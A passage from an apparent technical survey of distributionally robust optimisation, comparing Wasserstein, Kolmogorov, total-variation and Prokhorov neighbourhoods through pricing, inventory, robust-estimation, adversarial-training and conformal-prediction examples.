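If customers are less clustered than this, with a density that never exceeds a fixed number B, the square-root inequality from the second section limits SAA's Wasserstein regret to a multiple of √ε. A strict allowance then no longer worsens the rate, but it can still worsen the constant. Feng proves this for every B above 17/8 and any allowance that is a fixed multiple of ε. With B = 12, which means that at most 12% of customers have limits within any hundredth of the price range, the regret under such an allowance is at least about 3.46√ε as the radius shrinks. Without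 the allowance, it can be held to about 1.41√ε. A seller who insists on the Kolmogorov guarantee thus faces at least 2.4 times as much Wasserstein regret. The proof places customers in two separate price ranges so that a high and a low price earn almost the same. The allowance forces the seller to favour the high price whenever it is slightly better, and a small shift can then move the limits of a block of customers just below that price.

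### A random discount

Feng also gives a pricing rule that a seller could use. It computes SAA's price and subtracts a random amount, drawn evenly between 0 and t. A customer whose limit falls by a distance d is lost to this rule with a probability of at most d/t, so a Wasserstein shift of ε loses at most a share ε/t of customers. A fixed discount of t gives the same protection but costs twice as much on average. With n independent records, which may come from different distributions, the rule's worst-case regret is at most

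- 2ε + t/2 + 8/√n under Kolmogorov shifts
- 2√ε + t/2 + ε/t + 8/√n under Wasserstein shifts.

(These are the bounds from Feng's appendix. The main text has t in place of t/2.)

For a $100 cake and a Wasserstein radius of 10 cents, ε is 0.001 and the best value of t is about $4.47. With a very long record, the rule guarantees a regret of at most $10.80, compared with $12.65 for the fixed discount. Under a Kolmogorov radius of 0.001, the rule's guarantee is about $2.44, while SAA's is 20 cents. The finite-sample term adds $8 to each guarantee with 10,000 records. With 100 records it adds $80, which leaves hardly any guarantee.

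A seller who worries only about Wasserstein shifts can do better with another of Feng's rules. It finds the price band of width √(2ε) with the highest average revenue on the past data and draws a price at random from it. With a long record, the regret is at most √(2ε), or $4.47 in the example. The improvement comes from comparing bands with each other. A shift of ε can change the difference in average revenue between two bands of width t by at most ε/t, so the proof allows for the shift only once.

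For pricing, one policy can give some protection under both distances, but it can't in general match the best policy for each. Feng shows that the rates in the table still hold if the two radii differ by a fixed factor. The results cover only this problem and assume the seller knows the radius and the most that each past customer would have paid. Most shops know only who bought at the price they charged. Feng notes that learning from such sales records, or learning which kind of shift to expect, would require a different model.

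### Is the largest neighbourhood a safe choice?

A decision-maker who can't choose between the distances might take the largest ball. When outcomes lie in a range of width M, this means replacing a Kolmogorov radius of ε with a Wasserstein radius of Mε. As Besbes and colleagues point out, any policy's guarantee for the larger ball also holds for the smaller one inside it. The size of that guarantee depends on the problem.

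The baker loses nothing by preparing for the larger ball, because SAA's order and the bound on its regret stay the same.

The cake seller does worse by guarding against a Wasserstein shift when the shift is bounded in Kolmogorov distance. With M = $100, a Kolmogorov radius of 0.01 becomes a Wasserstein radius of $1. SAA guarantees a regret of at most $2 under the Kolmogorov radius, while the price band guarantees at most $14.14 under the Wasserstein one. If the Kolmogorov radius falls to 0.0001, SAA's guarantee falls a hundredfold, to 2 cents, but the band's falls only tenfold, to $1.41. The seller can lose actual revenue too, not only a tighter guarantee. A seller who prepares for a Wasserstein radius of $1 with the fixed discount takes $10 off the price, and so loses $10 on each sale if all customers would still pay $100.

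The skier does even worse with this conversion. For trips of up to 365 days, a Kolmogorov radius of 0.01 becomes a Wasserstein radius of 3.65 days. The guarantee for the delayed purchase is then about 31 per trip, although buying skis at the start never costs more than 10. The capped policy, which uses the Kolmogorov radius directly, guarantees 1.32. If outcomes have no upper bound, no Wasserstein ball contains the Kolmogorov ball, so the conversion is impossible.

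### Worst-case loss or worst-case regret?

A decision-maker who has chosen a neighbourhood must also choose what to minimise over it. DRO minimises the worst-case loss. The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between a decision's loss and the loss of the best decision for the same distribution.

DRO and minimax regret can disagree when some distributions are noisier than others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) give a small example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. A forecaster must guess either 0.3 or 0.6 and is judged by expected squared error. The outcome is either always 0.1 or a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. For the constant outcome, the guesses have losses of 0.04 and 0.25. For the coin toss, they have losses of 0.29 and 0.26. DRO picks 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26 instead of 0.29. But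 most of the loss under the coin toss is unavoidable, since even the best possible guess, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. Minimax regret compares each guess with the better of the two under each distribution, and picks 0.3 because its loss is at most 0.03 higher, while that of 0.6 can be 0.21 higher.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case that favours DRO. Suppose model A has a loss of 0 in the first city and 1 in the second, model B has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has a loss slightly above 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Minimising worst-case regret selects B, because regret in the first city is measured against A's loss of 0, which makes C's regret there slightly larger than B's. DRO selects C, whose loss is almost the same as B's in the first city and less than half of B's in the second. Few people would choose B over C, and the only reason to do so is a comparison with A, which fails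 completely in the second city.

As the last section noted, DRO also does well on regret when the best achievable result changes little between nearby distributions. Besbes and colleagues make this precise. For long records, a version of DRO that can randomise its decision satisfies

worst-case regret of DRO ≤ R + D,

where R is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, and D is the largest difference between the best achievable results for two distributions up to 2ε apart.

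To see why, suppose the decision-maker knows the historical distribution, and take a policy whose regret never exceeds R. Its result is always within R of the best achievable one, so its worst result over the ball is at most R below the lowest best achievable result in the ball. DRO's worst result is at least as good. DRO's regret under any distribution in the ball can therefore exceed R by at most the difference in best achievable results between two distributions in the ball. Those two distributions are at most 2ε apart.

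If D is at most a constant times R, DRO's regret shrinks at the best possible rate. This condition holds for pricing under Wasserstein shifts, where D and R are both proportional to √(Mε), although the known bounds show only that DRO's regret is within a factor of about 12 of the minimum. The condition fails in the forecasting example, where the best available guesses incur losses of 0.04 and 0.26, so D is 0.22, about seven times R.

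### What minimising regret does to an order

Constant factors can matter even where the rates agree. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, compare three ways to choose how many newspapers to order when each costs 0.1 and sells for 2. They draw 1,000 demand samples from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and use a Wasserstein ball of order 2 and radius 10.

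| Method | Order | Worst-case profit | Best-case profit | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Minimising worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

DRO orders less than SAA because profits are lowest when demand falls. Minimising regret leads to a larger order than SAA's, because an unsold paper costs only 0.1 while a missed sale costs 1.9 in profit. DRO's worst-case profit is 1.02 higher than that of the regret-minimising order, but its worst-case regret is 5.72 higher. SAA's regret is about twice the minimum, as in the bakery example of the last section. With a smaller margin on each paper, minimising regret can lead to a smaller order than SAA's.

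For smooth losses with a single best decision, Fiechtner and Blanchet find little reason to replace SAA. As the radius shrinks, the gap between SAA's decision and the one that minimises worst-case regret shrinks faster than the radius, whereas the gap between SAA's decision and DRO's usually shrinks in proportion to it. When the loss is the squared error of a forecast, SAA minimises worst-case regret exactly, at any radius and for any Wasserstein order of at least 2, provided outcomes have no upper or lower limit. Regret here is the squared distance between the forecast and the future mean. That mean can move equally far in both directions, so the historical mean is the safest forecast.

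Minimising regret can also be harder to compute. It is feasible in the one-product newspaper problem. But when losses are made of several linear pieces and many quantities are uncertain, even evaluating the worst-case regret of one decision is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. DRO remains tractable for the same losses. Fiechtner and Blanchet offer a faster approximation, which in their experiments stayed close to the exact answer wherever they could compute one.

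Kurtz and van Parys (2026) raise a different objection in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*. They argue that minimising regret can lead to decisions more optimistic than simply trusting the data, because it gives missed opportunities as much weight as disasters. In the newspaper table, for example, the order that minimises regret has a lower worst-case profit than SAA's. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether to order more or less should depend on the stakes, and that ordering more is sensible when papers are cheap and sales are profitable. Their reply is convincing for a vendor who can afford a profit of 166.55 instead of 167.57. It would be less convincing for a firm that a bad year could bankrupt, because the size of the loss matters more to such a firm than whether another decision would have avoided it.

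### When the radius is unknown

This section has so far assumed a known radius. Economists face a similar problem when they don't know how biased an estimate is. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, reanalyse two estimates of how much an extra newspaper raises voter turnout in a US county. One is 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09 and an unknown bias. The other, which they treat as unbiased, is 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14. They combine the two so that the mean squared error is never more than 44% above that of an oracle, an imagined analyst who knows how large the bias could be. The usual practice of testing for bias and then picking one estimate can have a mean squared error 118% above the oracle's.

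Their method works because the difference between the two estimates is a noisy measurement of the bias. A seller with only past records has no such measurement of how far future customers will differ from past ones.

Kurtz and van Parys propose a method that doesn't require choosing a radius in advance. For each radius, they compare a decision's worst-case loss with the lowest worst-case loss that any decision could guarantee. They then choose the decision that keeps this gap small at every radius. Users must still choose which distance to use in advance.

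The cake seller can apply the same idea to revenue. Suppose all past customers would have paid $100, and the Wasserstein radius could be anything from zero to $1. A discount of $5 guarantees revenue within $5 of the best possible guarantee at every radius, and no other fixed discount keeps the gap as small across the whole range. The $10 discount, which is best at a radius of $1, falls $10 short of the best guarantee if nothing changes. The $3.16 discount, which is best at a radius of 10 cents, falls almost $15 short if the radius is really $1.

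## Should learning discard unusual data or prepare for it?

The bakery's records show demand for 90 loaves on one day, 20 more than on any other. The baker may have written 90 when customers wanted 60, or a coach party may have stopped in the village. A baker who suspects a recording error should discount that day, while one who expects more coaches should prepare for more days like it. A TV radius of 0.1 allows for both explanations, because it limits only how far apart the past and future distributions are.

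If the baker drops the 90 and applies SAA to the other nine days, the order falls from 65 loaves to 60. A baker who fears that future demand will differ from past demand can use DRO instead. If demand never exceeds 100 loaves, an order of 69 has the lowest worst-case cost within a TV radius of 0.1. The table gives the average daily cost of the three orders in two cases. In the first, the 90 was recorded by mistake and should have been a 60. In the second, the records are right, but the 60-loaf day becomes a 100-loaf day in future.

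| Order | Cost if the 90 was a mistake | Cost if a 100-loaf day appears |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (discard the 90) | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| 65 (SAA) | 12.0 | 29.0 |
| 69 (DRO) | 14.4 | 28.2 |

### Corrupted past or different future

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* explains the conflict by timing. In robust statistics, something has corrupted the records before anyone uses them, and the future follows the clean distribution. In DRO, the records are clean, and the future changes after the decision. Write C(a, μ) for the expected cost of decision a under μ, as before. The two approaches then choose a to minimise different quantities:

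- DRO: the maximum of C(a, μ) over all μ in the ball
- Robust statistics, in an optimistic form: the minimum of C(a, μ) over all μ in the ball

The second rule is optimistic because a statistician who already has the corrupted records can hope to undo the corruption. In the bakery, the best case for any order replaces the costliest day with one that costs nothing. The order with the lowest remaining cost is then 60 loaves, the same order the baker would choose after deleting the 90.

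A similar rule produces the median. Give each sample xᵢ a weight ωᵢ, and choose an estimate θ and the weights together to minimise Σ ωᵢ(θ − xᵢ)², subject to Σ 1/ωᵢ = n². For any θ, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |θ − xᵢ|, so a sample ten times as far away gets a tenth of the weight. With these weights, the sum equals the square of the average distance, which is smallest when θ is the median. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that optimistic versions of DRO reproduce many other estimators from robust statistics. They also trace the term "distributional robustness" to Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that resist outliers.

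*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) objects that the optimistic rule is the opposite of a robust one, since it judges each decision by its best case. Its defenders' only argument is that it resembles estimators already known to be robust. The objection is fair, because if the 90 came from a real coach party, the optimistic baker has discarded the most useful day in the record.

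In *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) attribute the difference to what each approach assumes about the distribution on which a decision will be judged. Robust statistics assumes that this distribution is well behaved, for example that its variance is limited. DRO usually lets it be anything in the ball, so the worst case pushes outlying points even further out. If the worst case is restricted to well-behaved distributions, DRO also resists outliers, and Zhu and colleagues note that it is then minimax optimal when data are unlimited. For example, a baker who knows that demand can't exceed 75 loaves would treat the 90 as an error, however pessimistic they were. This explanation is more useful than timing because it shows that the baker needs to find out whether demand could really reach 90.

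### Mean and median

The choice of distance also affects how much an unusual point should count. Suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution, whose mean and median are both 0, and the sample is large enough to make sampling error negligible.

If data follow a standard normal distribution, an adversary with a TV budget of 0.01 can replace 1% of them with the value 1,000. The mean then rises by about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The median rises most if the adversary takes the 1% from below zero. That leaves 49% of the data below zero, so the median moves up to the 51st percentile of the clean data, which is about 0.025. If the adversary used one million instead of 1,000, the mean would rise by about 10,000, but the median would still rise by only about 0.025. A Kolmogorov budget of 0.01 sets the same limit for the median, because the share of data below any point can change by at most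 0.01, but it sets no limit for the mean.

Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of samples that an adversary must change to make an estimate arbitrarily bad. It is 1/n for the mean of n samples, since changing one sample is enough, and about one half for the median.

A Wasserstein budget of 0.01 reverses the ranking. The mean can't move by more than the average movement of the samples, so it changes by at most 0.01. To raise the median from 0 to m, the adversary must lift all the points between 0 and m up to m. The normal density near zero is about 0.4, so this moves a fraction of about 0.4m of the data by m/2 on average, which uses about 0.2m² of the budget. Setting 0.2m² = 0.01 gives m = √0.05, or about 0.22. The median can therefore change about 22 times as much as the mean, even though only about 9% of the data move and none of them by more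 than 0.22.

Like SAA's price, the median is vulnerable here because it depends on how many samples lie on each side of a threshold, and small movements can carry many samples across. But the adversary has to choose movements that do this. A faulty instrument that adds 0.01 to every reading moves the mean and the median by 0.01 each.

### When every sample may have moved

Chao and Dobriban prove that under order-2 Wasserstein contamination no estimator has a lower worst-case squared error than the sample mean. They consider n samples with an unknown mean and a variance of at most σ², from a distribution of unknown shape. The result holds at every radius ε, so knowing the radius would not help. For data on the line, the lowest possible worst-case error is

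- ε² + σ²/n if the adversary must move every sample by the same amount
- (ε + σ/√n)² if the adversary can coordinate different movements across the samples.

With 100 samples, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.01 without contamination, 0.02 under a constant shift and 0.04 under a coordinated one. More data reduces the sampling error, but under either shift the expected squared error cannot fall below ε².

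The upper bound in the second formula has a short proof. The clean sample mean typically misses the truth by σ/√n, and the contamination moves the sample mean by at most ε, so the total error is typically at most ε + σ/√n. To show that no estimator does better, Chao and Dobriban use normal data and an adversary who pushes every sample in the direction of the clean mean's error. If the adversary must alter the samples independently and has only a small budget, the most harmful strategy is to stretch the data away from the true mean, which adds noise instead of bias.

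They find the same for linear regression. With p coefficients, a fixed set of inputs and contaminated outcomes, ordinary least squares achieves the lowest possible worst-case prediction error, (ε + σ√(p/n))². Its worst-case squared error in estimating the coefficients is within a factor of four of the minimum.

An average isn't always the best choice, though. Suppose the data are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 whose centre is unknown. Without contamination, the midpoint between the smallest and largest of 100 samples estimates the centre with an expected squared error about 17 times smaller than the mean's. The extreme points are the most informative, but they are also the easiest to attack. An adversary with an order-2 budget of ε can use it all on one of the n samples and move it by ε√n. With 100 samples and ε = 0.05, the smallest sample can move by 0.5 and the midpoint by 0.25,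 while the mean can move by only 0.05. Chao and Dobriban therefore switch from the midpoint to the mean once ε exceeds about 1/n. They leave open which estimator is best in a range around that value.

Local averages can also be optimal. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) establishes the best rate for estimating a probability density at a point under Wasserstein contamination. For a density on the line with a limited slope, and an order-1 radius of ε, the squared error from n observations shrinks like the larger of n^(−2/3) and ε^(2/3). The second term follows from the slope rule in the third section. A statistician estimates the density by averaging a bump of width h and height about 1/h over the data. The bump's slope is about 1/h², so contamination changes the average by at most about ε/h². Blurring the density over a width h adds an error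 of about h. The two errors are equal when h = ε^(1/3), which makes the squared error about ε^(2/3). Under Huber contamination, by contrast, a few points placed near where the density is being estimated can badly distort such an average.

### How little must one assume about clean data?

Under TV contamination, no estimator of the mean works for every clean distribution, because the clean distribution might itself have 1% of its mass at 1,000. Zhu and colleagues build on a weak condition called resilience, which Steinhardt and others introduced earlier. A distribution is resilient if deleting any fraction η of its mass moves its mean by at most ρ. For a standard normal distribution and η = 0.02, deleting one tail moves the mean the most, by about 0.05. For any distribution with a variance of 1, the mean moves by at most about 0.14.

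Suppose the clean distribution is resilient and the contaminated one, which the statistician knows exactly, lies within a TV distance of ε.

1. The statistician looks for any resilient distribution within ε of the contaminated one and reports its mean.
2. The reported distribution and the clean one are then within 2ε of each other.
3. We can therefore turn either of them into their common part by deleting at most 2ε of its mass. By resilience with η = 2ε, the mean of the common part is within ρ of both means.
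4. The reported mean is therefore within 2ρ of the true one.

With 1% contamination, the error is at most about 0.1 if the clean distribution is as resilient as the normal, and about 0.29 if we know only that its variance is 1. The argument works in any number of dimensions.

For finite records, however, whose TV distance from any continuous distribution is 1, the search in the first step may find nothing. Zhu and colleagues solve this by extending the Kolmogorov distance, also called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, to many dimensions. They choose a set 𝓗 of functions that each turn an outcome into a single number, and define

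sup over f in 𝓗 and over t of | P(f(X) ≥ t) − Q(f(X) ≥ t) |.

This is the ordinary Kolmogorov distance if 𝓗 contains only f(x) = x, and the TV distance if 𝓗 contains every function. For estimating a mean, 𝓗 contains all weighted sums. A bakery that records demand for bread, cakes and rolls would compute the Kolmogorov distance for every weighted total, such as twice the bread plus five times the cakes, and take the largest. For d products and n days, the distance between the record and the distribution that generated it shrinks like √(d/n).

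Two distributions that are close in this sense may share no mass, so the proof needs a new third step. If two distributions on a line are within a Kolmogorov distance of η, then deleting the highest fraction η of the first and the lowest fraction η of the second leaves the first with a mean no higher than the second's. Each deletion moves a mean by at most ρ, so the first mean was originally at most 2ρ above the second. Applying this in every direction gives an error of at most 2ρ, where η is now 2ε plus a multiple of √(d/n). The guarantee also holds for any contamination the new distance allows, including small changes to every sample, which a TV radius would exclude. Zhu and colleagues don't provide a fast way to do the search. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) estimates the whole clean distribution more directly, by selecting which samples to keep, and proves that its error shrinks at the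 best possible rate under its contamination model.

Zhu and colleagues also extend resilience to Wasserstein contamination. Estimating the mean doesn't require this, because the plain average is already optimal. But a Wasserstein budget of ε lets a share ε/t of the samples move by t, which can change the average square by about εt, and t has no limit. Extreme points therefore matter when estimating a variance, even under a Wasserstein radius. Because a Wasserstein adversary moves points without removing them, Zhu and colleagues replace the deletion test with one based on movements that bring points closer to the mean of the result. They require that no such movement within the budget changes the quantity of interest much. Any two nearby distributions can both reach some midpoint distribution by such movements. Each point travels from its place in one distribution towards its place in the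 other, but stops if it reaches the mean. This midpoint serves the same purpose as the common mass in the earlier proof. If the fourth moment (the average fourth power) is limited, the average square can be estimated to within a multiple of ε^(2/3).

### Worst-case losses in a different future

When the records are clean and the future may differ, the decision-maker needs to know how bad the expected loss of a given decision can become. Under a TV radius of ε, we can pair past and future outcomes so that at most a share ε changes. An outcome whose loss was already high leaves little room for harm, so the worst future takes the share ε with the lowest losses and moves it to the point where the loss is highest:

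worst-case loss = (contribution of the other 1 − ε to the average loss) + ε × (highest possible loss).

With an order of 65 loaves, the cheapest day in the record has a demand of 65 and costs nothing. Changing that day's demand to 100 loaves raises its cost to 105 and the average cost from 19 to 29.5. The DRO order of 69 lowers this worst-case average to 28.8.

A Kolmogorov radius of 0.1 allows a worse case, with an average cost of 35.5. The 60-loaf day can move to zero demand while the 65-loaf day moves to 100. These moves shift the cumulative curve in opposite directions on either side of the order, so it never differs from the old one by more than 0.1. If the loss only rises or only falls as demand increases, the Kolmogorov and TV worst cases are the same.

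If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss over a total-variation neighbourhood is infinite for every decision, so distributionally robust optimisation gives no basis for choosing between them. Researchers often avoid this by using neighbourhoods that only change the weights of the recorded samples. Every distribution in such a neighbourhood gives zero probability to events missing from the record.

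Under the TV formula, a classifier's worst-case error rate is its past error rate plus ε, up to a maximum of 1. This is because a correct answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, so in the worst future a share ε of all answers changes from correct to wrong. Below that maximum, DRO adds the same ε to every classifier's error rate and therefore ranks classifiers exactly as SAA does.

By the slope rule, the worst-case loss under an order-1 Wasserstein radius is at most

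average past loss + ε × (Lipschitz constant of the loss).

The bound is exact if the loss is convex and outcomes are unbounded. A convex loss approaches its steepest slope far out in some direction, so the adversary can move a tiny share δ of the mass a distance ε/δ that way. As δ shrinks, the increase in average loss approaches ε times the steepest slope. For a baker with no cap on demand, this adds 3ε to the cost of every possible order, so DRO and SAA again give the same order.

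The decisions differ when the slope depends on the decision. Suppose the baker forecasts demand from the temperature. Model A changes its forecast by 2 loaves per degree and has an average error of 5 loaves, while model B changes it by 1 loaf per degree and has an average error of 5.4. If future temperature readings may be off by 0.5 degrees on average, the worst-case errors are 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6 for A and 5.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 5.9 for B, so DRO picks B. Statisticians have long added penalties on large coefficients to stop models from fitting noise, a practice called regularisation. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) note in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that DRO with a Wasserstein ball is often equivalent to adding such a penalty. The penalty's weight is then the ball's radius, which is the average change in the inputs that the model should withstand.

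The slope of squared error grows without limit, so its worst case under an order-1 Wasserstein distance is infinite. Under the order-2 distance with radius ε, a linear model with root-mean-square error r and a coefficient vector of length |w| has a worst-case mean squared error of (r + ε|w|)². This worst case occurs when each error grows in proportion to its size, so the samples with the largest errors move furthest.

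### Adversarial examples and margins

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, such as a photograph with a few faint changes. In adversarial training, developers replace each training input with the most harmful version within a distance ε, and train the model on the result. This is DRO with an infinite-order Wasserstein ball, because

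sup of E_μ ℓ(x) over μ within ε of ν = E_ν [ max of ℓ(x′) over all x′ within ε of x ].

The left side can't be larger, because when each future sample is paired with a past sample at most ε away, its loss can't exceed the highest loss within ε of that past sample. The two sides are equal because the adversary can move every past sample to the worst point within ε, and the resulting distribution is still in the ball. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. It also notes that protecting against the finite-order ball of the same radius is a stricter requirement, because that ball is larger. Adversarial training changes the image but not its correct label, so *Adversarial flows* (2024) uses a distance that becomes infinite if any label changes. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the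 attack as a single map from every input to its altered version, and searches for the most harmful map.

A classifier's protection against such attacks comes from its margin, the distance between a correctly classified input and the nearest point where the answer changes. Suppose a camera gives each loaf a darkness score, and in the past data every good loaf scores 40 and every burnt one 60. One rule rejects loaves scoring above 41 and another rejects those above 50. Neither makes any errors on the past data, so SAA rates them equally. If new lighting adds 2 points to every score, the first rule rejects every good loaf, while the second still makes no errors.

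The threshold of 50 works like the lowered price in the fourth section. The discount left past buyers some distance above the price, and the margin leaves past inputs some distance from the boundary. The calculation is the same too. Under an order-1 radius of ε, at most a share ε/γ of inputs can move by γ or more, so

worst-case error ≤ (share of past inputs that are wrong or have a margin below γ) + ε/γ.

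With a radius of 1 point, the threshold of 50 can misclassify at most 10% of loaves, while the threshold of 41 can misclassify all the good ones. Under an infinite-order radius of 1, no loaf can move 10 points, so the threshold of 50 makes no errors. A wide margin has no downside in this example, whereas a discount always reduces revenue. When the scores of good and burnt loaves overlap, a wider margin for most loaves may require misclassifying a few others.

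A TV radius gives no reason to prefer either threshold, because the worst-case error is ε for both. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) likewise finds a close link between Wasserstein balls and adversarial training, but no strong theoretical link between adversarial training and balls that only reweight the data.

### Attacks on the training data

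A TV radius suits an attacker who can add or replace only a small share of training records but can write anything in them, as is usual in data poisoning. If the system will later face clean data, robust statistics is the natural defence, because the false records carry no information about future cases. A Wasserstein radius, usually of infinite order, suits an attacker who can make only small changes to each input.

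Small changes can also poison training data. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) studies attackers who slightly alter all the training inputs to teach a model the wrong patterns, and shows that adversarial training defends against them. If every altered input lies within ε of the original, the original distribution lies in the infinite-order Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the altered one. The model's loss on the original data therefore can't exceed its worst-case loss over that ball, so training that makes the worst-case loss low also keeps the loss on the original data low.

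Preparing for the worst can thus protect against corrupted records as well as a different future. This works for any distance, as long as the ball around the records contains the distribution that matters. The drawback is excessive caution. If the 90 was a mistake, the DRO order of 69 loaves costs 14.4 a day, which is below its guaranteed maximum of 28.8 but above the 11 that an order of 60 would have cost. Discarding data offers no such guarantee if the future changes. Some systems face both corrupted records and a changing future, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) treats the two problems together.

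### Diffusion models under a Wasserstein shift

Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to training examples. To do so they estimate the score, which gives the direction in which noisy data become more probable most quickly. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, ask how well a score learned from clean samples of one distribution works for another within an order-2 Wasserstein radius of ε. For d-dimensional data in a bounded region, they construct an estimator whose worst-case average squared error is at most a constant times

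1 / (n (T − t₀) t₀^(d/2)) + ε² / (t₀ (T − t₀)),

where n is the number of samples and the noise process runs from time t₀ to time T. The first term is the cost of learning from limited data, and the second is the cost of the shift. The estimator doesn't need to know the radius.

The shift has a larger effect at early times because there is less noise to mask it. As in the second section, noise turns two data points a distance s apart into overlapping bell curves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these curves, a standard measure of how easily they can be told apart, is s² divided by twice the variance of the noise. At early times that variance is roughly t₀, and averaging s² over the best pairing gives at most ε², which explains the ratio ε²/t₀.

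Luo and colleagues also prove that for small t₀ and ε, no estimator can avoid an error of this order from the shift, whatever the sample size. With four-dimensional data, t₀ = 0.005 and ε = 0.05, the sampling and shift terms are equal at 80,000 samples if we ignore constants, and more data soon helps little. If the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, learning becomes easier, but the shift adds as much error as before.

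These results take the Wasserstein radius as given. Such a radius suits a change of camera that alters all images slightly. If users start asking for a new kind of image, very different from the training data, even a small share of such requests can require a large radius, which weakens the guarantee.

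## What if every sample moves a little and a few are corrupted as well?

Suppose a bakery weighs its flour deliveries. The scale rounds every weight to the nearest 100 grams, and in one entry out of a hundred someone types 500 kg instead of 50 kg. The rounding alone puts the TV distance between true and recorded weights at 1, as in the second section. The typing errors alone put the Wasserstein distance at about 0.01 × 450 = 4.5 kg, a radius that also allows every entry to be wrong by 4.5 kg. A small Kolmogorov radius can cover both kinds of error if the weights vary widely, but not if most deliveries weigh almost exactly 50 kg.

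Real records often contain both kinds of error. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, separated "local inaccuracies" such as rounding from "gross errors" such as misplaced decimal points, and thought it normal for 5–10% of a dataset's values to be wrong. One colleague had reported 8–12% gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical data. Rounding usually does less harm, but Hampel notes that it undermines the theory behind unusually precise estimators for uniform data, such as the midpoint in the last section.

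Gross errors can also be hard to spot. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, replaces 15% of a standard normal distribution with a normal distribution three times as wide. The resulting density still looks almost normal, but the median now estimates its centre more precisely than the mean, which is the better estimator for purely normal data.

### Small moves for most samples, any move for a few

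Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, had already proposed a definition that covers both kinds of error. An estimator is robust if a small change in the distribution of the data can cause only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, whatever the sample size. The definition relies on the Prokhorov distance, which is the smallest ε such that

μ(A) ≤ ν(A^ε) + ε for every event A,

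where A^ε contains every outcome within ε of A. Volker Strassen proved in 1965 that this is equivalent to a condition on couplings: we can pair draws from μ and ν so that at most a share ε of the pairs are more than ε apart. It is easy to see why such a pairing is enough. If X lies in A, then Y lies within ε of A, unless the pair is one of the few that are further apart.

The Lévy distance applies the same idea to cumulative curves on a line. It is the smallest ε such that

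F(x − ε) − ε ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + ε) + ε for every x.

Without the horizontal allowance inside the brackets, this would be the Kolmogorov distance.

The mean is not robust by Hampel's definition, because a single sample can change it by any amount. The median of standard normal data is robust. As the last section showed, replacing 1% of the samples raises the median by at most about 0.025. A Prokhorov distance of 0.01 also lets each remaining sample increase by up to 0.01, so the median rises by at most about 0.035 in total. An order-1 Wasserstein budget of 0.01 could move the median by 0.22.

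A weakness of the Prokhorov distance is that it uses one number for both a length and a probability, so its value depends on the units. Suppose every past customer would have paid up to $100 for a cake. In the future, 97% will pay up to $99.90 and 3% will pay nothing. The Prokhorov distance is 0.1 if we measure prices in dollars, 0.03 in thousands of dollars, and 1, its maximum, in cents.

Two separate budgets solve this problem. Let r be the local budget, which is a distance, and s the global budget, which is a share of samples. We then require a coupling with

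P(|X − Y| > r) ≤ s.

The cake example needs r = 10 cents and s = 3%, whatever the units.

This description helps the seller far more than any single distance does. The TV and Kolmogorov distances are both 1, so they give no protection. The Wasserstein distance is about $3.10, so the fourth section's rule gives a discount of √(100 × 3.10), or about $17.60. With two budgets, a discount of 10 cents is enough. Everyone who would have paid x will still pay x − r, except for at most a share s of customers, so the discounted price earns at most r + Ms less than the best past revenue. The two-part argument from the fourth section then shows that the regret is at most 2(r + Ms), or $6.20 per customer, compared with about $70 for the larger discount. In the example, the 10-cent discount has no regret, while the $17.60 discount has a regret of about $17.

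The seller gets this better guarantee by assuming more. Half of all customers could lower their limits by $6 under the Wasserstein radius, but only 3% could lower theirs by more than 10 cents under the two budgets.

### Prediction intervals with two budgets

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use these two budgets to widen prediction intervals. They show that every distribution in the neighbourhood results from moving each sample by at most r and then replacing a share s of the samples with arbitrary values. If s is zero, the neighbourhood is an infinite-order Wasserstein ball, and if r is zero, it is a total-variation ball.

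As the third section explained, conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals by a threshold on the model's past errors. Suppose a future error exceeds a threshold q. Then either the past error paired with it exceeds q − r, or the pair is among the share s that are further apart. The share of future errors within the threshold can therefore fall as low as, but no lower than,

F(q − r) − s,

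where F is the distribution function of the past errors. To cover a share 1 − α of future cases, the user finds the threshold that a share 1 − α + s of past errors do not exceed, and adds r. With n past errors, the coverage is then at least

⌈n(1 − α + s)⌉ / (n + 1) − s,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 past errors, a target of 90% and s = 2%, this is 89.9%.

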